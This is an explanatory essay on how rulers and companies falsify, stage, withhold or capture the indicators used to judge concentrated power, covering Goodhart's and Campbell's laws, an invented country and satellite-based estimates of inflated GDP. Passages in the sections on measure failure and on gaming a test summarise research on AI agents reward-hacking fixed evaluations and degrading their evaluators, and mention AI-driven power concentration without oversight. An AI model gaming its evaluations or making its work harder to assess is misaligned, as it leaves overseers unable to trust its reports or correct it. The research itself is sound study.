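# How governments and companies hide or game the indicators of concentrated power

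## What are indicators of concentrated power, and what counts as gaming them?

Concentrated power is the ability of a person, government or company to act without effective constraint. Nobody can observe that ability directly, so outsiders judge it by indicators such as official statistics, election results, expert ratings, auditors' reports and company filings. The officials, governments and companies being judged often produce these indicators themselves or choose the people who do. This lets them game an indicator, which means improving it without changing what it is supposed to measure. They can also conceal the facts behind it from people entitled to judge them.

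### Power without effective constraint

The word "effective" is essential to the definition. A constitution may let parliament reject the budget, but if any member who tried would lose their seat, or worse, the president faces no constraint on the budget.

Political scientists tend to measure how constrained a government is. *Constraining Governments* (Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova, 2020) defines accountability as constraints on a government's use of political power, and concentrated power is roughly what results when accountability fails. Polity IV, a dataset on political regimes, scores similar constraints on the chief executive from 1 to 7. According to the University of Bremen's *Executive Constraints Concept*, 1 means unlimited authority, 5 means substantial limitations, and 7 means that the chief executive has equals or superiors. The limits can come from any group able to hold the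 executive to account, including the ruling party in a one-party state, so a leader can be constrained without democracy. For example, a party leader whose colleagues can remove them is more constrained than a dictator nobody can remove, even if neither has won a fair election.

The same test works for companies, which are constrained by boards, shareholders, regulators and rivals. Stead and Hobbs's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts the far end of the range at a small group whose power over the majority nobody can meaningfully contest or undo. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a similar outcome, in which a tiny number of people control the most capable AI systems with no effective oversight.

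Power is hard to observe partly because of the concept itself. The political scientist Robert Dahl defined A as having power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do, but no one can observe what B would otherwise have done. *The AI Power Disparity Index*, a proposal for measuring power among the groups that shape AI, draws on theory to add that an actor may have a capacity and never use it, or may suppress debate so thoroughly that there is no visible dispute.

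Constraints are just as hard to observe, because the good ones work by deterrence. If a court has not struck down a law in ten years, its judges may be afraid of the government, or ministers may take the court so seriously that they drop unlawful bills before introducing them. The court's record would be the same in both cases, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

### What the indicators look like

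Gisselquist (2013), in *Evaluating governance indexes*, observes that measures of governance draw on perhaps a wider range of data than measures of other topics, largely because facts about things like corruption are so hard to collect. A plain example of each main kind:

- An official statistic: the monthly inflation rate. It does not measure power, but voters use it to judge a government, and a government that can set the figure at will has escaped one constraint.
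- An election result: the incumbent wins with 54 percent of the vote and the loser concedes. That suggests a rival could win next time, whereas 97 percent suggests that none could.
- An expert rating: *Freedom in the World*, in which the organisation Freedom House rates countries using experts' knowledge of each case.
- An oversight report: the national auditor finds that the defence ministry spent money parliament never approved.
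- A company disclosure: an AI developer tells a regulator how many arithmetic operations it used to train a model. This quantity, called training compute, serves as a rough guide to how capable the model might be.

These five indicators can depend on one another. Experts who rate a country read its election results and audit reports, and some of the best-known indexes combine other people's surveys and ratings. So even when all five indicators agree, they may rest on one corrupted source. An observer wants an independent check, meaning evidence on the same fact from a source that the watched actor does not control.

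### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Two old observations about measurement come up whenever people discuss gaming, usually as if they were one.

In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each bank tended to pick the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily until then. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdowns looked worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". Goodhart (2006), in *The ECB and the Conduct of Monetary Policy*, stated the law in the same words three decades later. It began as a joke. In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart’s law* (2018), Goodhart calls it a throwaway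 line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities that have set a target want to announce success, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the outcome.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came later, in *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This version drops the statistical language and extends the law to exam marks, hospital waiting times and anything else with a target attached. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) worry that people have since stretched the term so far that its meaning is ambiguous.

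The American social scientist Donald Campbell was thinking about public programmes and the officials who run them. Campbell (1979), in *Assessing the impact of planned social change*, argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Campbell added that it will also become more apt to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". (Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably got there before Goodhart.)

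Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being informative once it becomes a target. This requires no dishonesty, since people change what they do to meet the target, and that can break the correlation that made the measure useful. Campbell's law concerns people with something to gain, and it predicts damage to both the number and the activity it measures. Campbell's example was the police clearance rate, the share of crimes that a force solves. Under pressure to raise it, some police did not record complaints until they had solved them, which corrupted the number. Some also helped burglars get lighter sentences in return for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, probably including ones the burglars had not committed, which corrupted the justice process itself.

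For indicators of power, Campbell's law is usually the better guide. Campbell compared Chicago's vote counts with its census figures. People in the region trusted the census but suspected the vote counts, even though the vote had far more elaborate safeguards, and Campbell thought they were right. Votes decided jobs, money and power, whereas until recently nobody had used the census to decide anything political. Campbell admitted that the evidence was mostly anecdotal, but the argument has held up well enough in other settings. *Governance by indicators and the re-politicisation of expertise* (Beaumont and Sending, 2026) describes the same pattern in international rankings of states, where influential rankings attract gaming, which threatens their authority once it becomes public knowledge.

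### Five moves in an invented country

A government or company whose power is being measured can game the indicators in five ways: falsifying numbers, setting up institutions for show, withholding information, staying outside the scope of reporting, or gaining control of whoever does the measuring. Halvia, an invented country of ten million people, uses all five in the example that follows. Its president is gathering power. An analyst abroad scores Halvia every year on the seven-point scale of executive constraints, using public documents and a few phone calls, and gave it a 5 last year.

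Falsification is knowingly reporting a number or record that is untrue. For example, Halvia's statisticians calculate inflation at 14 percent, and the president's chief of staff orders them to publish 8. The analyst can't detect the order from the bulletin, which comes out on time with the usual tables. A second source might reveal it, such as a university that collects shop prices or a run of wage claims, all for 15 percent. The chief of staff stepped in at the last stage, but Rahman (2020), in *Overview of corruption in the production of statistics*, points out that corruption can enter at any stage from data collection to publication, and a price that a collector never wrote down is harder to find than one that somebody crossed out.

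The president's office vets every candidate for parliament, including the thirty who will sit as the opposition. Parliament still meets, holds question time and televises its debates. The analyst sees 120 members, three parties and a minor government bill on dog licences that failed in March. This is staged oversight, in which elections, legislatures or watchdogs keep their outward form but cannot constrain the ruler. Counting debates will not expose it, so the analyst would do better to ask when parliament last stopped something the president badly wanted.

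The president then doubles the security service and classifies its budget. Halvia now publishes fewer figures, but the accuracy of the remaining ones hasn't changed. The analyst can still detect the omission, because the published ministry budgets leave 9 percent of total spending unexplained. If the president also classifies the total, the analyst knows that something is missing but not how much.

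Halvian law requires companies to report any AI model they offer to the public. One company builds a model that sorts citizens' messages for the security service and offers it to nobody else, so it lawfully files no report. An analyst who checks the public register finds it complete, with no late filings. Nobody has lied or refused a lawful request, but the law's reporting scope (the activities, models or organisations that a disclosure rule covers) leaves out the system that matters.

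Finally the auditor-general retires. The president appoints the ruling party's former treasurer and cuts the audit staff by a third. The audit office listed eleven complaints in last year's report, but this year it finds spending in good order, under the same seal and in the same format. The office is now a captured watchdog, meaning that those it oversees control its appointments, budget or information. An optimistic analyst would still read the new report as progress. The new auditor may even believe it, since a smaller staff did find fewer problems.

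On this evidence Halvia gets another 5.

Of the five moves, only the inflation figure required anyone to write down a false statement. Even that would become unnecessary if the president also captured the statistical office, because a loyal director can guess what number the president would like. Staging and capture overlap, and a single body can be both staged and captured. They differ in what the observer relies on. An observer relies on the existence and activity of a staged parliament, but on the content of a captured auditor's report.

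### What is not manipulation

Inaccurate statistics are common, and most are not deliberately manipulated. Aragão and Linsi (2022), in *Many shades of wrong*, borrow a definition from the scholar Kenneth Prewitt that helps identify those that are. He defines political interference in statistics as seeking partisan or regional advantage by shaping a statistic against the judgement of a nonpartisan statistical agency. This requires both that someone is seeking an advantage and that the agency's experts would have produced the statistic differently if left alone.

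Honest error is not gaming, because it meets neither half of the definition. Even counting the containers that cross a border is difficult, and two countries' records of the same trade often disagree. Such errors should not reliably favour the government, so an observer can test for gaming by checking whether the mistakes do. The test is only rough, because an honest method can also err in one direction. The American census of Campbell's day missed many young Black men, and Campbell still ranked it above the Chicago vote count.

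Choice of method is harder to judge, because international standards deliberately leave room for it. Aragão and Linsi cite an estimate of what foreign direct investors held in unlisted Danish companies, which ranges from 22 to 156 percent of Denmark's GDP depending on which accepted procedure the statistician follows. Using any of these procedures is legitimate, but if a minister presses the statisticians to choose one that gives a flattering result, Aragão and Linsi count it as manipulation. Although no rule has been broken, the office would otherwise have published a different figure.

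Weak statistical capacity is different from manipulation, but it makes manipulation easy. Morten Jerven's research in West African statistical offices, which Aragão and Linsi draw on, found that governments quite often do not know even roughly how many people they govern or what their national income is. Their statisticians have to guess, so a politician need only encourage a more convenient guess. The statistician who supplies it may not feel dishonest, because there was no accurate figure to falsify.

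A government can also game a number without interfering with the statistical office. If Halvia's president bullied shops into cutting the prices of goods in the inflation basket, the statisticians could do everything right and still publish a misleading rate. This is staging, applied to prices instead of a parliament. Aragão and Linsi studied three scandals, in Argentina, Brazil and Greece, and found that governments rarely published a number that statisticians knew to be plainly wrong. Governments more often used convenient guesses, convenient methods and indirect tricks of this kind. The study covered only cases in which governments had been caught, so it doesn't show how common these practices are among governments in general, but its finding is a reason not to define gaming as lying.

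Secrecy needs its own test because some of it protects the indicator. A statistical office that hides which shops its price collectors visit is protecting the index from officials who might pressure the shopkeepers. Argentina's statisticians refused to hand over such a list. Police forces and armies also have secrets whose publication would get people killed. A reasonable test is that secrecy is legitimate when a law made openly permits it, the reason for it would still hold after a change of government, and someone outside the control of the actor being monitored can see what the public cannot. Keeping Halvia's security budget secret would pass this test if a committee not chosen by the president could read the budget and object. The analyst cannot read the budget in either case, but can find out who sits on the committee and who appointed them.

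## Why are these indicators easier to corrupt than most?

Indicators of concentrated power are easier to corrupt than most because a government or company that gains power can also gain more ways to distort them. Hospital managers can shorten the published waiting time by keeping patients off the list until a bed is nearly free. But they don't appoint the national auditor, and they can't jail a reporter or rewrite the law on medical records. Cheating also doesn't get easier for them as waits grow longer.

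Indicators of concentrated power become easier to corrupt as a ruler gathers power. A ruler who escapes constraint gains control over the ministries that keep the records and can appoint or dismiss the people who do the measuring. The prosecutors who should punish a false report now answer to the ruler who ordered it. The error in the indicator therefore depends on the amount of power it is supposed to measure, as with a thermometer that works well until the patient has a high fever and then reads normal. Repeating the measurement does not correct this kind of error.

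An indicator of power can be least reliable when it matters most, because power can bring control over the statisticians, regulators and courts that keep the indicator accurate. How unreliable it becomes depends on how quickly that control follows. A company may dominate its market without controlling the regulator or the courts, so it controls its own records but not the penalties for falsifying them. A new president with a large majority may need years to replace the statisticians, and the figures remain fairly good until then.

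### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures behind Goodhart's law into four kinds, according to what makes a measure stop tracking its goal. Three of the four can happen without cheating.

In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the true value plus random noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for noise that raised them. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of decision-making agents, gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that the loss can be mild when the true value and the noise both follow bell curves. If the two are independent and the true value has twice the variance of the noise, the true value behind a very high score averages about two-thirds of that score. They call this case benign because higher scores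 still mean better results. They also construct a case in which huge errors are far more common than huge true values and tend to occur when the true value is low, so selecting for high scores drives the true value towards its minimum. Their model contains no malicious players, but a government that can publish any number it likes, and most wants to do so when the truth is bad, would produce roughly this pattern of errors.

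Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that held over the ordinary range fails outside it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for. Similarly, a bigger election win suggests a more popular government only up to a point.

Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own action. Building many windmills where the wind is strong will slow the wind. Likewise, a donor who notices that well-governed countries have anti-corruption commissions may pay other countries to set them up. Those countries will then have commissions, but they may still lack whatever produced both the commissions and the good government elsewhere.

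Adversarial Goodhart, the kind that matters most for power, requires a second actor with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it by where the motive comes from. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by offering a reward. The name comes from a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the money. In adversarial misalignment, the actor already had its own goals, and the regulator either did not know or was not wary enough. Most rulers who are gathering power fit this second case, because they want to look constrained whether or not anyone rewards them for it.

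Manheim and Garrabrant model Campbell's law with two equations. The observer's score is M<sub>R</sub> = G<sub>R</sub> + X, where G<sub>R</sub> is what the observer cares about and X is everything else that affects the score. After seeing this rule, the agent favours cases in which M<sub>A</sub> = G<sub>A</sub> · X is high, where G<sub>A</sub> is what the agent wants. This makes G<sub>A</sub> correlate with the score near the top of the scale, even if the two are otherwise unrelated, so an observer who picks high scorers also picks what the agent wanted.

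Suppose the experts behind a governance index give credit for every new oversight body. The president of Halvia, the invented country from earlier, creates an integrity commission and lets it dismiss judges. The commission raises Halvia's score and also gives the president control of the courts. A lender that rewards the most improved countries would be rewarding this way of seizing power, although nobody has falsified anything.

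To game an indicator deliberately, an actor must be capable enough to work out the rule and exploit it, and governments have long been that capable. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI models trained against an imperfect score, left out adversarial effects because its models were too weak to produce them. It warned that its results might not hold for more capable models.

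### Paying to change a score

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats the question of how much gaming an observer should expect as a game between two players, called Jury and Contestant. In its opening example, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child does at school, but if a school admits pupils on that basis, parents can fill the attic with books nobody reads.

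Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each case. Contestant sees the rule and may change the case before Jury judges it, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so Contestant gains 2 by turning a rejection into an acceptance and will change the case only if that costs less than 2. Jury succeeds when its verdict matches the verdict the true standard would give the original case.

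Whoever sets the standard can allow for gaming by raising it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) works through a case in which the true standard is a score of 50. If candidates can add two points to their scores but not three, a published standard of 50 lets in people whose real score is 48. A standard of 52 keeps them out and restores perfect accuracy, but qualified candidates with real scores of 50 or 51 then have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to reach it.

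Hardt and colleagues prove that Jury can efficiently compute a nearly optimal rule when costs are what they call separable. This means that each state has its own cost and moving between states costs the difference, as with books. Their method beat a standard classifier on spam data from a Brazilian social network, even when there was only a little gaming and the costs they assumed were somewhat wrong. They also prove that, for costs in general, even an approximately optimal rule is NP-hard to find, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because they imply that between any two states a move in at least one direction costs nothing. A government bears some cost both when it replaces a real court with a sham one and when it changes it back.

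A more serious problem for indicators of power is that some actors can game them much more easily than others. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) describes this difference between social groups and finds that it can make a classifier more unfair. The governments that can game an indicator most easily are the ones the observer most wants to catch.

Suppose a lender requires a score of at least 5 on the seven-point scale of executive constraints, and the loan is worth 2 to a government. Halvia's true score is 2, but its president controls the auditors and the press, so each faked point costs only 0.4. A neighbouring country has a true score of 5 and independent auditors, so each faked point would cost it 3. Halvia fakes three points for 1.2, and both countries pass. If the lender raises the bar to 6, Halvia fakes four points for 1.6 and still passes. The neighbour fails because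 faking the one point it needs would cost more than the loan is worth, so the stricter rule excludes only the country whose government is actually constrained. Faking would cost Halvia as much as it gains only if the lender required a 7, the top of the scale.

The lender could keep its rule secret instead, but Hardt and colleagues doubt that secrecy would work reliably. Rules leak, and outsiders can often work them out from the lender's decisions.

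### What silence is worth

People who monitor power often have to interpret an absence of bad news. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 governments hold unconstrained power. A warning, such as a critical audit or a newspaper investigation, appears for 80 of those 100, and a false warning appears for 90 of the other 900.

If no one interferes, 830 governments set off no alarm, and only 20 of them are unconstrained. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the probability of unconstrained power from 10 percent to 2.4 percent, which is reassuring. Of the 170 governments that set off the alarm, 80 are unconstrained, so an alarm raises the probability to 47 percent.

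If the unconstrained governments suppress three alarms in four, 60 more of them join the silent group, which grows to 890 and now contains 80 unconstrained governments. The probability that a silent government is unconstrained is then 9 percent, barely below the observer's starting estimate. An observer who doesn't know about the suppression will still believe it is 2.4 percent.

Suppression also makes the remaining alarms less credible. The constrained governments can't suppress theirs, so all 90 false alarms remain, alongside only 20 true ones. The probability that an alarm is true falls from 47 percent to 18 percent. A ruler who dismisses the latest report as another false accusation can then point out that more than four in five alarms are false.

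| True alarms suppressed | Probability after silence | Probability after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 47% |
| Three in four | 9% | 18% |
| Seven in eight | 10% | 10% |
| All | 11% | 0% |

At seven in eight, the alarm sounds equally often for both kinds of government, so it is useless for telling them apart. Past that point, the absence of an alarm becomes mildly suspicious, at least to an observer who knows the indicator is being manipulated.

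The example treats all unconstrained governments alike, but a government's ability to suppress alarms should grow with its power. A government that could suppress one alarm in four would set off the alarm 60 percent of the time, while one that could suppress three in four would set it off only 20 percent of the time. An observer who ranked the two by number of alarms would mistake the more powerful government for the less powerful one.

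### Gaming a test and degrading the tester

In the game between Jury and Contestant, Contestant can change the case but can't change Jury. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, consider what happens when an agent can also change its evaluator. They use "Goodhart regime" for an agent gaming a fixed evaluation and "Campbell regime" for an agent degrading the evaluation itself. Their results are about AI agents, so they apply to governments only by analogy.

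Wang and Huang prove two propositions about the Goodhart regime. The first concerns an agent that divides limited effort among many aspects of its work, only some of which the evaluators score. If the score influences the agent at all, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into the unscored aspects, and normally puts in less. Wang and Huang say this is an instance of a result that the economists Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1991. The second proposition concerns AI agents that use tools. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, and many pairs can fail in their own ways. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the number of pairs, the share of the work that the evaluators cover shrinks towards zero. Auditors would face a similar problem with a government whose agencies keep finding new ways to combine their data and powers.

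Wang and Huang conjecture that below some level of capability an agent gains most from real work, and that above it, in the Campbell regime, the agent does better by spending part of its resources on making its work harder to assess. They also conjecture that just past this threshold, a more capable agent may leave the people who rely on it worse off. Their argument assumes that evaluators cover no more of an agent's work as the agent becomes more capable, which they call plausible but not undeniable. They also do not prove that, in general, the agent's best strategy switches only once as its capability grows.

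In the Campbell regime, an agent degrades the evaluation itself, but only by making its output harder to grade, which is mild by political standards. A president can make spending harder to audit by spreading the budget over forty special funds, and can also replace the auditor. Adding measures helps against an actor who is gaming a fixed evaluation, but an actor who can degrade the evaluation can corrupt the new measures too.

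### Rulers who govern by managing information

Dictators used to advertise their brutality, but Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue in *Informational Autocrats* that many recent ones concentrate power by persuading citizens that they are competent. Their examples include Hugo Chávez in Venezuela, Vladimir Putin in Russia, Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore, who pioneered the approach. Such rulers hold elections, tolerate some opposition, and hide whatever violence they still use.

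Guriev and Treisman collected data on leaders who took power after 1945 and ruled a non-democracy for at least five years. Of those who started in the 1980s, 62 percent had more than ten political killings a year, against 28 percent of those who started in the 2000s. The share who held over 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59 percent of those who started in the 1970s to 16 percent of those who started in the 2000s. Between the same two groups, the share who first came to office through an election rose from 14 to 56 percent. Guriev and Treisman think that rulers still aim to concentrate power and have changed only their method, though someone who judged power by killings, prisoners and ballots would think that rulers had become far more constrained.

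If modern autocrats hide their violence, a count of recorded violence will miss some of it. Guriev and Treisman reply that human rights monitoring has improved, which should push the recorded numbers up. The general trend in killings therefore probably holds. The counts of political prisoners are more doubtful, because some rulers now charge their opponents with ordinary offences, such as illegal elk hunting in one case.

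*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) formally models the argument. A ruler is either competent or incompetent. A small informed elite knows which, but the public has to infer it from living standards, state propaganda and what the elite says in independent media. If the public decides the ruler is incompetent, it revolts. The ruler can pay for propaganda, censorship, the elite's silence or more police, but this spending lowers living standards, which the public observes directly.

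Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), an early version of the model, explains why people might believe propaganda. A competent ruler can demonstrate competence for free, while an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence and sometimes spends the money on something else. A convincing claim therefore comes more often from a competent ruler, so it is rational to give it some weight. In the model, hard times also lead a ruler who relies on censorship to spend relatively more on censorship and propaganda. Turkey's growth fell from 7.8 percent in 2010 to 0.8 percent in 2012, while the number of journalists in jail rose from 4 to 49. This is consistent with the model, but one country over two years is weak evidence.

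The Gallup World Poll offers a broader test. It asked people in more than 120 countries whether their media had a lot of freedom. Guriev and Treisman compared the answers of people with higher education degrees, their stand-in for the informed elite, with everyone else's. Where the press was free, the two groups gave similar answers. As press freedom fell, the less educated became more likely than graduates to say their media had a lot of freedom, and the gap reached almost 8 percentage points. This fits the theory, but the gap is modest, a degree is a rough measure of political knowledge, and people in unfree countries may not tell a pollster what they think.

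### Why rulers do not lie about everything

Powerful rulers can lie easily, but they still publish some accurate information, partly because they need it themselves. A president who exaggerates the harvest still has to decide how much grain to import. *State Censorship* (Shadmehr and Bernhardt, 2015) describes an earlier model by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin in which the ruler sees the economy only through media reports that the ruler may have distorted. Censorship then keeps citizens quiet but makes it harder to get good work out of officials. A ruler could keep accurate figures in private, but then more people would know the secret, and statisticians who have learned that the president likes good news may inflate the private figures too.

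Another reason governments don't hide more bad news is that people find out. Workers who have lost their jobs know there is a downturn, and Guriev and Treisman report that the Kremlin has dealt with bad economic news largely by blaming foreign enemies instead of censoring it. Exposure can also badly damage a leader. In 2000 a tape that appeared to implicate Ukraine's president, Leonid Kuchma, in the killing of a journalist set off protests that eventually led to the Orange Revolution.

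Suppressing bad news can also hurt a ruler. In Shadmehr and Bernhardt's model, the media sometimes uncover news about the ruler, who can spend resources to suppress it before citizens decide whether to revolt. Citizens know this, so when they hear nothing, they suspect the ruler is hiding something. If the suppressed news was only mildly bad, they may imagine something worse. The ruler therefore does best to suppress only news worse than a certain threshold, even when suppression takes no resources.

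The ruler would do even better by committing to censor slightly less, because citizens would then be less suspicious of silence. But unless that commitment is binding, the ruler will be tempted to censor each new bad story. *A dynamic model of censorship* (2024) reaches a similar result. When no news arrives, a bad agent who can censor may lose office sooner than one who can't, because nobody would believe a promise not to censor.

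These models predict that lying will usually be partial. A government would admit to a poor year but hide a disastrous one. It would hide more where the media are weak, as Shadmehr and Bernhardt find in their model, because citizens there have less reason to interpret silence as censorship. It would also allow some warnings, because complete suppression makes silence suspicious. By extension, it would lie least about things citizens can check, such as the price of bread, and most about things they can't, such as the size of the security service.

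A ruler's own need for the truth does little to protect indicators of power. A president needs to know the real inflation rate to run the economy, which should limit how inaccurate official economic figures become. But no president needs an honest public report on whether parliament can block the budget, because the president already knows. Rulers also have less reason to fear exposure as their power grows, since a lie hurts them only if somebody can still act on it. Ukraine's protesters could take to the streets, but a ruler who controls the courts, the press and the police has less to fear from protests. Foreign lenders and investors may still be able to punish such a ruler, but they have more reason to check the inflation rate than the independence of the judges.

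## How much do governments inflate their economic figures?

The best-known estimate is that autocracies overstate their yearly economic growth by about 35 percent, so true growth of 3 percent is reported as about 4 percent. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, reached that figure by comparing the growth governments report with the increase in night-time light recorded by satellites. It is much more certain that autocracies overstate growth than by how much. Some democracies probably inflate their growth figures too, and so do local officials who want to impress their own government.

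The best-measured case of rulers misreporting about themselves is gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what an economy produces in a year. GDP does not measure power, since a country can grow quickly under a dictator or a parliament. But voters, lenders and party bosses judge leaders by growth, the leaders' own agencies usually calculate it, and satellites provide an independent check on nearly every country. Satellites cannot observe whether judges are independent, so there is no similar estimate for courts or parliaments.

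### Measuring growth from orbit

American military weather satellites have recorded night-time lights worldwide since 1992, and finance ministers can't alter the data. Each cell of roughly one square kilometre has a brightness score from 0, for darkness, to 63, the most the sensor can register. Researchers average these scores across a country. As people grow richer, they light more streets, shops and building sites, so the average tends to rise with the economy.

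The elasticity between the two is the percentage by which GDP rises when light rises by 1 percent. Henderson and colleagues, who introduced economists to the method in 2012, estimated it at about 0.28 across countries. Martinez asks whether the elasticity is higher in autocracies, which would mean that the same increase in light comes with more reported growth.

An earlier study, Magee and Doces's *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth* (2015), had asked something simpler: do autocracies report more growth than their lights predict? They do, but an honest government could have the same record if, say, it was slow to bring electricity to its villages. Martinez's method allows for constant differences of this kind. He sets it out in the 2018 version of his working paper, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2017), with this regression:

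ln(GDP<sub>it</sub>) = μ<sub>i</sub> + δ<sub>t</sub> + φ<sub>0</sub> ln(lights<sub>it</sub>) + φ<sub>1</sub> FWI<sub>it</sub> + φ<sub>2</sub> FWI<sub>it</sub>² + φ<sub>3</sub> [ln(lights<sub>it</sub>) × FWI<sub>it</sub>] + ξ<sub>it</sub>

Here i is a country and t is a year. FWI is Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* score, rescaled to run from 0 for the freest countries to 6 for the least free. μ<sub>i</sub> accounts for permanent differences between countries, such as latitude, and δ<sub>t</sub> accounts for changes common to all countries in a given year. The two FWI terms allow autocracies to have more or less GDP for a given amount of light. The elasticity in the freest countries is φ<sub>0</sub>, and φ<sub>3</sub> is how much it rises with each step towards autocracy. The error term ξ<sub>it</sub> captures whatever the other terms miss.

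The working paper covers 179 countries from 1992 to 2008. It finds that the elasticity of reported GDP to light is 0.238 in the freest countries (φ<sub>0</sub>) and rises by 0.012 (φ<sub>3</sub>) with each of the six steps down the freedom scale, reaching 0.31 in the least free. When light grows by 10 percent, the freest country therefore reports about 2.4 percent more GDP and the least free reports 3.1 percent more. If the extra light reflects the same real growth in both, the least free country's government has multiplied its growth figure by 1.3.

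The published article raised the estimate to 35 percent. By then, the data covered 184 countries and ran to 2013, according to a summary from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute. The 35 percent applies to the growth rate, so true growth of 3 percent would be reported as 4.05 percent (3 × 1.35). After ten years at those rates, the economy would have grown by 34 percent, but official figures would show growth of 49 percent.

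An exaggeration of this size changes which countries look successful. In an interview with the Harris School of Public Policy (2022), Martinez said that five of the 20 fastest-growing economies between 1992 and 2013 were democracies according to official figures, but ten were after his correction. Over the working paper's shorter period, China's economy more than tripled according to official figures, but grew about two-and-a-half-fold after the correction. Economists still disagree about China, and some think its official figures have understated growth.

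The method can't detect a government that adds one percentage point to its growth every year, because the regression can't separate a fixed addition from other differences between regimes. The estimate is also relative to democracies. If every government overstated its growth by a tenth, φ<sub>0</sub> would absorb the exaggeration and the 35 percent would not change.

### Which figures they inflate, and when

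In the working paper, the gap appears only in investment and government spending, where statisticians rely on the government's own information. Martinez found no gap in exports or imports, which trading partners also record, or in private consumption, which household surveys help to check. This fits the prediction that rulers lie most about figures nobody else can verify. If light simply tracked economic activity differently in autocracies, the gap ought to appear throughout the national accounts.

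The gap is larger when a government has more to gain from exaggerating, such as in years when the lights suggest weak growth and in the year before an election. The strongest test uses the income limit for cheap loans and grants from the International Development Association, the World Bank's arm for poor countries. A government below the limit has a reason to look poor, and that reason disappears once the country crosses it. Among countries that started below the limit, the gap between more and less autocratic governments appears only after they cross. Differences in street lighting probably don't explain this, since there is no obvious reason for them to begin at an administrative threshold.

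The gap is also larger in countries that lack institutions to constrain the government, such as an elected legislature, a constitutional court or a central bank that controls monetary policy. It is absent among countries that subscribe to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard, a set of rules on the quality and availability of statistics for countries that want to borrow on international markets. The standard may discourage governments from inflating their figures, but governments that report accurately may also be more willing to subscribe. Later revisions to the GDP data do not remove the gap.

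### Could honest figures produce the same gap?

The gap could also come from differences in economic structure, since an autocracy that grows by expanding steelworks may add less light per unit of output than a democracy that grows by building suburbs. Martinez's regression already allows for a constant difference of this kind, so structure could explain the gap only if it changed as the economy grew, and changed differently in autocracies. He checked the mix of industries, the share of people living in cities, how tightly economic activity clusters geographically, access to electricity, initial income and the quality of statistical offices, and none of them explained the gap.

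Lights are still a crude measure of growth. In *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, Gibson, Kim and Li (2024) studied local areas in China, Indonesia and the United States. They found that the elasticity between light and GDP varies with the size of the area, the period, the satellite and whether the area is urban. In the United States, total light has been falling while GDP has grown. Across American counties, a 1 percent increase in lit area goes with a 0.27 percent rise in GDP, but a 1 percent increase in the brightness of lit places goes with a rise of only 0.03 percent. They also reran Henderson and colleagues' original data. The model explained 77 percent of the changes in GDP within countries when the lights were credited with trends common to every country, and 21 percent when they were not.

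*Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) explains part of this variation with a theorem showing that a measured elasticity combines the true local relationship with two distortions, one from noise and one from the size of the areas and how unevenly activity is spread within them. Two countries that report their figures honestly could therefore have different elasticities because one's economic activity is concentrated in its capital. However, these distortions could explain Martinez's result only if they grew with autocracy, and his check on spatial concentration is some evidence that they don't.

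Martinez's strictest test gives every country its own elasticity. This removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, so the result depends only on changes in how free each country is. The estimate for the least free countries falls from 1.39 to 1.22, and the evidence for it becomes fairly weak (p = 0.085).

| How Martinez estimated it | Growth multiplied by | True growth of 3% becomes |
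|---|---|---|
| Working paper, "not free" countries against "free" ones | 1.11 | 3.3% |
| Working paper, least free countries, each country with its own elasticity | 1.22 | 3.7% |
| Working paper, least free countries, steady rise along the scale | 1.30 | 3.9% |
| Published article, autocracies | 1.35 | 4.05% |
| Working paper, least free countries, each score estimated separately | 1.39 | 4.2% |

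The rows compare different groups of countries, so we would expect their values to differ. All the values are above 1, but they vary widely, and the 35 percent figure is only one estimate from that range.

Changes of satellite are less worrying. Sensors age, drift and get replaced, but a new sensor affects every country in the same year, so the year term absorbs any effect common to all of them. It would not absorb a change that affected bright countries more than dim ones. Martinez tested for satellite changes and for cities too bright for the scale, and the gap remained in both tests. Regan (2025) has since helped to build a global series from 1992 to 2023 that corrects for both problems and for light that spills into neighbouring areas. In low-income settings, this series predicts local development better than the raw data do. Running Martinez's regression on it would be a useful check.

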